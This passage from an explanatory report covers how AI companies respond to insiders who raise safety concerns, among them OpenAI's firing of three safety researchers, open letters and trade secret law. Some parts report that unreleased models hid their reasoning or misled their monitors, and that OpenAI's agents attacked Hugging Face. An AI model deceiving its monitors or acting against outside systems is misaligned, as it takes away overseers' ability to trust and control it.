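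The timing of a firing is weak evidence of retaliation against safety staff, because raising concerns is their job. Suppose that nine in ten safety researchers raise a serious concern in any three months. Then about nine in ten of those fired for reasons unrelated to safety will also have raised one in the three months before. Learning that a fired researcher had recently complained therefore increases the odds of retaliation by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. By contrast, if only one accountant in a hundred reports a danger in any three months, the same timing could increase the odds a hundredfold.

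Comparing the dismissed insider with colleagues is more informative, but the public evidence is mixed. Pachocki warned publicly about a race to build models that people can't monitor, and he is still chief scientist. According to NPR, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for a slowdown, using the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to fire everyone who expresses such views. But it could still tolerate criticism among colleagues while punishing staff who work closely with outside critics.

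A similar comparison could test the company's account. If many OpenAI employees use Signal with disappearing messages and keep their jobs, it is hard to believe that this mattered much in the decision. Only OpenAI knows how many do, and how it treated the others its security staff questioned in September. It also knows why it questioned these people. Investigators who look hard enough at almost any employee's phone will find a broken rule. A company could therefore retaliate by choosing whom to investigate, even if every violation it reported was real.

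Investigators could see that someone had turned on the setting that deleted messages, but not what those messages contained, so the phones couldn't prove a leak or clear anyone of one. The researchers can't publish confidential material to defend themselves, and OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

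Sometimes it is unclear whether the people who dismissed an insider knew about the disclosure. The former head of cybersecurity at Meta-owned WhatsApp had to file a third amended complaint before a federal judge let his retaliation claim proceed in November 2026. The judge found he had plausibly alleged that Meta's executives knew or suspected he had made protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). There is no such doubt at OpenAI, because the company's own statement praises the three for their willingness to speak up.

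Both sides may also be sincere. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the cause was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If frightened managers misread an ordinary chat as a leak, that would explain much of what is publicly known, including the vague accusation, the sudden dismissal and the researchers' inability to recognise what they are accused of. The firings would still be unfair to the three, but they might not be retaliation.

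### The employer's case

Leaks happen, and a leaked model design can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. OpenAI had reason to worry. Free Press Journal notes that weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested a man on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Trade secret law also gives companies a reason to act, because a company that ignores leaks may find it harder to sue the next person who takes its secrets.

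Many safety researchers, including Aschenbrenner, want AI companies to guard their secrets more closely. Secrecy also serves the cause Korbak and his colleagues were campaigning for, because if a design that hides a model's reasoning also makes the model more capable, leaking its details helps competitors copy it. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026 but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI was therefore not unusually strict in treating designs as off limits to evaluators.

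Private, self-deleting chats also make it harder for a company to trace a leak, whatever they contain, because they leave no record to check. Korbak may be right that security-minded people in Silicon Valley use them routinely, but a bank would still probably discipline traders it found doing business in disappearing messages. OpenAI's research leaders make a reasonable point that their work requires "a high degree of trust", since a company can't give safety staff wide access to its secrets if it has no idea where they go.

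Security and privacy explain why OpenAI won't publish its evidence, but not why, by the researchers' account, it wouldn't give them a written explanation. They already know any secrets the accusation involves, so a letter naming the document and the date would reveal nothing new. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with its specific concerns. A lawyer would probably advise OpenAI to refuse, since anything it wrote could become evidence in a lawsuit. But the lack of a letter is the weakest part of OpenAI's case, because a company that had found a clear breach would usually gain from stating it precisely to the person responsible.

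In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), who help AI whistleblowers, attack OpenAI's credibility more broadly. They argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for doing so, and that it disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. The second criticism is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI says it worked out that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. They also say that OpenAI kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, which is harder to excuse. This record is a reason not to rely on the company's word alone, but it doesn't show whether Korbak, Balesni or Wang mishandled anything.

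### Rebuttal and reorganisation

Employers also respond to disclosures in public, sometimes without addressing the complaint. Leike resigned in May 2024 with a warning about OpenAI's priorities. *OpenAI exodus*, a post from that month, recounts his most checkable complaint, that the company had starved his team of resources and broken its public promise of computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with a long joint post about the company's approach to safety. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their assurance that it would be fine if a higher safety bar "pushes out release timelines". The post didn't mention the promised computing power, but readers who had not followed the details could easily take it for a rebuttal.

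A flat denial is riskier for the company because it can turn out to be false. Microsoft's denial of the Indian test held for some time but now makes its other denials less believable. Companies can also question whether the insider was in a position to know. After Frances Haugen took internal research from Facebook to the press and Congress in 2021, the company stressed that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. Those were legitimate points about how much weight to give her opinions, but they had no bearing on the documents, which Facebook's own researchers had written.

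Companies often disband the safety team involved in a dispute. OpenAI disbanded the one that Leike had led with the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and said that it was spreading the work across the company. Platformer describes this as a familiar sequence at technology companies, in which managers lose enthusiasm for a safety team, its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Such a reorganisation may not punish anyone, so it wouldn't appear in counts of retaliation, but it removes the staff best placed to notice the next problem.

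### Concession, usually without the insider

Near and Miceli distinguish between stopping a practice and punishing the person who reported it, and that distinction fits these cases well. Google announced changes to how it reviews research and handles departures on the same day in February 2021 that it fired Mitchell. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after Kokotajlo had already left. In October 2026 an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three people it had just fired.

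Agreeing with a recommendation is much easier for an employer than reinstating the insider. Reinstating the insider would mean admitting that the dismissal was wrong, while a change of policy can look like something the company had already planned. OpenAI, for example, could truthfully point out that Altman had promised weeks before the dismissals to admit outside evaluators. So a concession is fairly good evidence that a complaint had merit, or at least had become embarrassing, but poor evidence about why the insider lost the job.

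### Internal channels and what they promise

Most insiders raise their concerns within the company first, so a good internal channel could prevent many of these disputes. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after its exit agreements came to light. Staff can report to managers, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and states that confidentiality agreements don't stop staff from reporting to government agencies. Anthropic's safety policy of the same month set up an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. A similar promise at OpenAI could have exposed its old agreements years earlier.

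When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven leading developers in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, began a campaign that summer asking the others to publish theirs. Publication lets outsiders compare the policies and find gaps, and lets employees read the rules without logging in to an internal system that records who opened them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

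There's very little evidence that these channels work. A company could provide some by publishing how many reports it received, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still worked there two years later. Individual cases are a poor substitute because the successes tend to stay private, but the known ones aren't encouraging. Aschenbrenner says he received a warning for his memo. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive. He no longer works at OpenAI, which now says it agrees with the proposal's goal.

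The dismissed researchers' case also exposed a gap in standard policies. These cover internal channels such as managers and hotlines, and the law adds regulators, but METR is neither. It is a private organisation that OpenAI invited in, and it has a duty to form its own opinion even though OpenAI controls its access. An employee who tells METR's staff about a problem may be cooperating with an audit or leaking, depending on the topic, the app and what a manager meant by permission. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Until they do, cautious employees will probably say as little as they can. Wang worries that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", in which case even auditors with generous access would find less than they should.

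## Do resignations, open letters and anonymous accounts get a different response?

OpenAI accused Korbak, Balesni and Wang of mishandling confidential information. Many insiders avoid that accusation by revealing almost none when they sign an open letter, resign with a public warning, or talk to a reporter who withholds their names. In four cases between June 2024 and November 2026, employers mostly answered such disclosures politely, and in one case they joined in. But these disclosures gave officials very little to investigate.

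### Thirteen signatures and four requests

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The Hill also listed Anthropic, where one of the DeepMind pair had worked before. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, yet their contracts let them complain only to the companies themselves. They asked AI developers to commit to four things:

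1. Make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

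OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. It had already largely met the first request by dropping the non-disparagement terms in its exit agreements a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic made a similar promise that July. Developers have partly met the second request. OpenAI's October 2024 policy covers reports made internally and to government agencies, but not to an independent expert body. No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth request, the one Achiam attacked.

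Legislators responded more slowly. Sayidali and colleagues describe two federal proposals to protect AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Congress had passed neither by that August. Even the proposals can't be credited to the letter alone, since Vox's reporting and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had already made the contracts notorious.

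### A letter that employers endorsed

Two years later, many more insiders signed a much milder letter. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if they had to, though some coverage described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

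The letter's signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Amodei's signature hardly counts as whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense, because their insider lacks the authority to stop the practice, and he has the authority to slow Anthropic down. The letter's explanation for why he doesn't is that competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. For junior staff, signing was closer to lobbying alongside their employer than to reporting on it.

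The user akrolsmir saved a copy of the public list of signatories on the first evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It contained 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relayed an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

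People with very different beliefs could sign the same letter. Seventy signatories left comments beside their names. One Anthropic employee wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while a colleague called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was somewhat likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Both points seem right. The letter shows that many insiders want the option of slowing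 down, but not how many of them are frightened.

The request was addressed to Washington. By October, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed a voluntary agreement that largely leaves the companies to police themselves, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The people who signed the request had hoped for something more binding and more international.

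### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced on social media on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic and that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, describes him as a 27-year-old Briton who moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

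Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed his thread in Turkish. He thought it had become more feasible for American developers to agree on the pace of development, and that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. He did not disclose any test results, documents or rule breaches.

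Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs backed the researcher who resigned, under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, observed that such resignations are common in the industry but most had been aimed at OpenAI. She treated the support of two serving colleagues as unusual.

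Anthropic did not immediately comment. Millions of people saw the post. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) collected reactions from people who seldom agree, including the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the writer Alex Berenson.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The evidence that Coxon prompted this is thin. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced similar fears just before the resignation, and Pachocki had favoured voluntary slowing in a blog post two days earlier. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, used the resignation to press Congress for mandatory incident reporting, and noted that Amodei had cited OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. Coxon may have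 influenced the timing of Amodei's call more than its content. The firmest commitment that followed was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Coxon's thread had not asked for.

### The New York hearing

Coxon testified at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports he appeared in person at the request of the speaker, Julie Menin, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He said an emergency "kill switch" might help for a while, but frontier development needed to slow down.

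A general warning gave the New York City Council a reason to summon the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Menin said she would go to court because SpaceX's AI unit did not attend. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

The warning was less useful once the companies' representatives took questions. Menin asked each of them to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that 1% would be as unacceptable as 20%. Menin called this "flippant at best", but nobody in the room could have proved Dwyer wrong. If an insider had told the council about a particular failed test, Menin could have asked when it happened, who knew and what the company did next.

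One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes her saying that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". Coxon, the council's main witness, would not have received a reward under the bill because Coxon hadn't reported a violation.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

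In late November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeats the main claims, which are that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that in some tests staff had found it difficult or even impossible to keep the systems under control.

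According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some sources thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several sources complained about their own bosses, which signing the July letter had not required. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

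Neither company is reported to have denied the central claims. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. The remark about internal models supports the sources' concerns, since the models they feared were already in use inside the companies.

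Politicians responded quickly but along party lines. The reactions IBTimes UK collected came mostly from Democrats and progressive activists. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. No law or investigation followed within days, but that is too soon to judge the response.

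Casar's request shows a drawback of anonymity, since a committee can't question a source whose name it doesn't know. The sources presumably stayed unnamed to keep their jobs, whereas Coxon could appear before the council because he had already quit.

### Do numbers protect people?

An employer can't easily punish a thousand people at once. If OpenAI had fired the 330 of its employees who signed the July letter, it would have lost its chief scientist and much of its research leadership. But OpenAI supported the letter and had no reason to punish anyone, so the case doesn't test whether signing in large numbers protects people who criticise their employer. Nor does it protect them from dismissal on other grounds. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all signed the letter and were dismissed, though nobody has published evidence that signing played any part.

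The 2024 letter is a better test, because its signatories were criticising the companies. There were only thirteen of them, so they relied for protection mainly on having left or on staying anonymous. Eight were former employees. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI withheld their names. The fifth, Neel Nanda, gave his name, but he worked at Google DeepMind, and the best-known grievances concerned OpenAI.

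Nanda was still at Google in 2026, when he signed "Pacing the Frontier". Two more of the seven people who signed openly in 2024, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed it, by then as Anthropic employees. Speaking out evidently didn't shut them out of the industry, although Anthropic competes with the company they had criticised.

Of the first 1,134 signatories of the July letter, 267 (24%) stayed anonymous even though their employers endorsed it, compared with six of thirteen signatories (46%) in 2024. Fear of the employer is an obvious explanation for some. Others may have signed before the companies took a position, or worried about strangers online or a future employer.

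The number of people who sign an open letter may matter more for the information it provides than for the protection it gives them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Without a public list of signatories, engineers who privately worry about the pace of development don't know whether their counterparts at rival companies worry too, and each company can more easily excuse itself by assuming that the others would never slow down.

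Staff also have leverage if enough of them might leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort put into it, partly because companies fear that their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys". He cites a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill. This is decent evidence that criticism works on companies that need to attract idealistic researchers, but it doesn't show how much pressure from staff mattered compared with pressure from everyone else.

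### What does a name add?

When insiders give their names, readers can check whether they held the jobs they claim, and critics can ask what they stand to gain. Coxon's resignation was hard to explain as self-interest. Hubinger and Marks were still paid by the company whose work they called potentially lethal, so they were unlikely to be exaggerating to please outsiders.

Many critics say such warnings are advertising. They argue that a company that describes its product as powerful enough to destroy humanity raises its valuation and invites regulation that hurts smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) relayed this charge and rejected it, because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in private for months. The timing does invite suspicion, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The theory fits the July letter best,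 because endorsing it required almost nothing of the companies and the letter asked governments to act. It is a poor explanation for the November report, because an executive who wanted publicity would not arrange for staff to call executives out of touch.

Putting a name to a warning is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about risk. Hubinger's estimate was also not very new. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's post did show that a senior employee would publicly give such an estimate about his own employer's field and add that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling AI much more capable than people.

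### What anonymity takes away

Anonymous insiders can criticise their managers more freely, but to avoid being identified they have to leave out the details that would let others check their claims. If a source tells a reporter that executives underestimate the risks, and 2,000 employees could have said so, the employer has 2,000 suspects. If the source describes a meeting about a named model's test results that only ten people attended, the employer has ten suspects and can search their phones in an afternoon.

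The November report fits this pattern. As other outlets retold it, the claims about deceptive models came without a model's name or the date of a test. Readers had to trust that Axios had checked its sources. Having two dozen sources is reassuring only if they knew things independently, because twenty people who read the same alarming message on an internal channel amount to one source.

### Are general warnings safer and easier to dismiss?

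A general warning may reveal no confidential information but still break a promise not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a former employee who wrote that the company was not "acting responsibly" could have lost vested equity. Coxon left both companies after they had stopped making such threats, so the first request of the 2024 letter, or the scandal that led to it, probably made his kind of resignation safer.

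Platformer complained in 2024 that the "Right to Warn" signatories gave few specifics, and in September 2026 Axios called the Anthropic warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". But Axios still told its readers in Congress to pay attention, and the executives agreed with Coxon instead of dismissing him. Agreeing may be more comfortable for a company than denying a specific fact. It admits nothing about the company's own conduct, while a false denial can be exposed, as Microsoft's was over the Indian test.

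Insiders who revealed little were received more warmly than those who named a particular failure, but they found it harder to hold anyone to an answer. Repetition probably made up for some of this. Coxon's warning came after the attack on Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of what he feared.

### Who helps insiders before they speak?

Several non-profit organisations try to help insiders get around these trade-offs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the group behind the campaign for published whistleblowing policies, has a service that lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information or their identity. This suits someone who has noticed something odd but isn't sure whether it is dangerous.

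Psst, which Amber Scorah co-founded, lets insiders deposit an account of their concerns in an encrypted digital safe. Its lawyers can look for others who have reported something similar, so that they can come forward together. The Signals Network offers legal advice, psychological support and help with the press to people who have decided to speak.

All three organisations rely mainly on donations, so an insider who has just lost a salary doesn't have to pay for advice. An employer may use the donors' views on AI to attack an insider's motives, which is a reason for the organisations to publish who funds them. Publishing this doesn't endanger any client. An organisation that wants more disclosures also may not be the best judge of whether a particular one is wise.

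Showing that these services work is as hard as showing that company hotlines do. When a lawyer quietly solves a client's problem, the case never becomes a public example, and describing it could identify the client. Published totals of clients, disclosures and jobs kept would be safer evidence.

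## How does secrecy change the response?

Insiders often leave out the details that would make a warning convincing, usually because of some form of secrecy. Commercial secrecy protects a company's products and how it makes them, through trade secret law and contracts. Security secrecy covers information that could help an attacker or a rival state. Technical secrecy can exist even when nobody hides anything, because outsiders can have the facts and still be unable to interpret them or reproduce the result.

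A single disclosure can involve trade secrets, dangerous information and claims that outsiders can't check. Suppose a safety tester finds that an unreleased AI model gives usable help with a biological weapon. The company may own the testing method as a trade secret, and the prompts that produced the answers would be useful to a terrorist. A reporter who got the whole transcript couldn't tell whether the biology in it would work. Even if the company waived its commercial rights, the tester would still have trouble making the case in public.

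| Kind of secrecy | What the insider may say | Whom others tend to believe | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | General criticism, if no contract forbids it; protected details only to officials or a lawyer | The company, until documents come out | Courts, and regulators with power to inspect |
| Security | Often only that a problem exists | Officials and the people they have briefed | Cleared officials and chosen evaluators |
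| Technical | Anything, if nothing else restricts it | The better-known expert | People with the skill, the model and the computing power |

### What makes information a trade secret

Under American law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, its secrecy gives it value, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, as the Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A company doesn't have to register a trade secret, so nobody tests its claim to one until there is a lawsuit.

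The condition about value matters most to insiders. Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if somebody else could profit from it. A training technique easily qualifies. The fact that a model failed a safety test qualifies less clearly, because disclosing it would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a competitor build anything. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, distinguish between a safety process, which might be a trade secret, and its findings, which might not be. They argue that AI employees could often report a danger without revealing any secret. That seems right about the finding alone, but an official who doubts the finding will ask how the testers reached it, and the answer may well be protected.

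Non-disclosure agreements usually cover far more than trade secrets, and employees tend to know their contracts better than the laws that protect disclosures. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed, according to their anonymous survey response, that reporting through government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. The law often protects such reports whatever the contract says, but employees who don't know this may still keep quiet.

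Outsiders can't easily challenge a claim of secrecy, because they would need to see the information to know whether it qualifies. In New Jersey, a court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its source code, which consisted mainly of general algorithms that arguably weren't trade secrets. Disclosure also revealed that the programmers had switched off a check for catastrophic errors, so the device could appear to work while running invalid code.

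### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Its machine, the Edison, handled only a small share of the tests the company sold, and ordinary commercial analysers did the rest. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, published almost no data and said she was protecting the technology from competitors.

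Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, recent graduates working at Theranos, saw the company's Edison blood-testing device fail quality checks. Shultz wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name to ask whether the company's way of handling accuracy tests was allowed. He also took his concerns to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, sent him a scornful reply. Shultz and Cheung both left in the spring of 2014. Shultz's grandfather George, a former US Secretary of State, sat on the Theranos board and believed Holmes. He had no published results to check either account against, so he had to choose between the word of a celebrated founder and that of a grandson in his early twenties.

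In 2015, after John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal began investigating Theranos, the company's lawyers accused two former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, of revealing trade secrets. A man waiting outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a letter threatening a lawsuit. Shultz found the lawyers at his grandfather's house, where they pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

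Theranos's trade secret claim looks weak, because a competitor would have gained nothing by copying a machine that gave wrong results. But Shultz and Cheung would have had to pay lawyers to prove that. In September 2015, shortly before Carreyrou's first article, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Inspectors visited that autumn, and the agency reported in January 2016 that the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. Carreyrou's sources could describe what they had seen, but the inspectors could demand the laboratory's records, and a company can't cite secrecy to refuse an inspection. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

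### The immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 mainly helps owners of trade secrets by letting them sue in federal court, but it also protects insiders who disclose secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report suspected violations of law. The provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives these insiders immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law, and it also covers documents they file under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts about confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

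Cheung's report to the laboratory regulator would qualify for the immunity today, because she would need only to suspect a violation and many rules govern medical laboratories. The tester with the bioweapon result may have no violation to suspect, in which case even a sealed letter to the right official could lead to a trade secret claim. The immunity therefore protects insiders least in areas where regulators have written the fewest rules.

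It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, academics or campaign groups either, so Shultz would still have taken a legal risk in speaking to Carreyrou. The EU's trade secrets directive is more generous. Katyal notes that it has exceptions for press freedom and for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in the general public interest. "Wrongdoing" may cover some dangers that aren't illegal.

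The Act protects insiders only from liability under trade secret law. It doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't excuse hacking or passing classified documents to someone without clearance. Katyal wants a similar exception in the main federal computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because employees may have to open files without permission to collect evidence.

### Tesla against Martin Tripp

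Martin Tripp was a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. In June 2018 Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that the factory was wasting large amounts of material and had put damaged battery cells into Model 3 cars. Tesla denied that any damaged cells had gone into cars. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told staff that an employee had carried out extensive sabotage. Tesla then sued Tripp, alleging that he had hacked its manufacturing software, sent gigabytes of confidential data outside the company and made false statements to the press.

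Tripp had gone to a reporter first, and the 2016 immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters. He filed a confidential tip with the SEC in July, a few weeks after the lawsuit began, but it couldn't protect his June disclosure to the press. Tesla put its losses at about $167 million. Tripp countersued for defamation, and Judge Miranda Du ruled against him on that claim in September 2020. At the end of the year, Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 to settle the case.

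The settlement doesn't prove that Tripp was wrong about the batteries, though it is sometimes taken that way. It shows only that he faced a claim he couldn't afford to lose. No jury heard evidence about whether damaged cells had reached customers, and no regulator is known to have confirmed that they did. An insider can be right about a danger and still lose a trade secret case, because the court considers what the defendant took and whom he gave it to. Tripp may still have misunderstood what happened to the damaged parts further along the production line.

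### Rule 21F-17 and the OpenAI complaint

SEC Rule 21F-17(a), adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no witness whom the statement had actually stopped from contacting it. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any financial award for reporting to the SEC.

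These cases made the rule a natural choice for OpenAI's insiders. In July 2024, two months after the company's exit agreements became public, they complained to the SEC that its contracts discouraged criticism, required staff to waive whistleblower awards, and required them to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Monolith had paid a penalty over a similar waiver. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025, and the SEC is not known to have brought any charge over it since. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a known charge doesn't show whether it investigated.

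The rule protects reports about securities law, so an insider who wants to report a dangerous model has to present it as a fraud on investors. According to Wilson and colleagues, the OpenAI complaint did this by arguing that the company had misled its investors by making public safety commitments and failing to keep them. They point out that a company that never promised to be careful can't have misled anyone by being careless, so its employees would have nothing to report to the SEC. This gives companies that want to avoid such reports a reason not to make safety commitments.

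### Can immunity make up for secrecy?

Katyal thinks that the 2016 immunity deserves more attention than it gets. She was writing about software that decides who gets a job, a loan or bail. The people it treats unfairly often don't know that a program was involved, and the owner can refuse to show them the code. Employees do know. In cases of fraud, she notes, tips from employees led to nearly 40% of initial detections, against 16.5% for internal audits. She gives five reasons why the immunity suits this problem:

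1. The secret stays secret, because only the insider, the lawyer and the government see it.
2. The person who comes forward probably understands the system, so officials don't have to start from the code alone.
3. The recipients must keep confidences. Patent examiners and drug regulators already handle trade secrets, and a company can seek compensation if the government reveals one.
4. "Violation of law" covers every kind of law, including the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.
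5. A company that knows its staff can go to an official has a reason to look for problems itself.

Her argument works well for discrimination, which is illegal, but less well for the dangers that now worry employees of frontier developers. Her fourth reason helps a little with those dangers, because a company that advertises a safety test and skips it may be deceiving its customers, and an insider could report that in confidence. Each new safety rule also extends the immunity, without any change to its text, by creating a violation that someone can suspect.

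Katyal acknowledges that companies may respond by showing sensitive systems to fewer people, which would leave fewer insiders able to disclose problems. Some employees may also take far more documents than they need. In a 2007 case, a federal court in Virginia said that whistleblower law doesn't authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of a company's documents. The fired Google researcher Margaret Mitchell faced a similar accusation when she searched her messages for evidence. An insider who follows Katyal's advice should probably take only the few documents that prove the point and give them to a lawyer.

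### Dangerous knowledge

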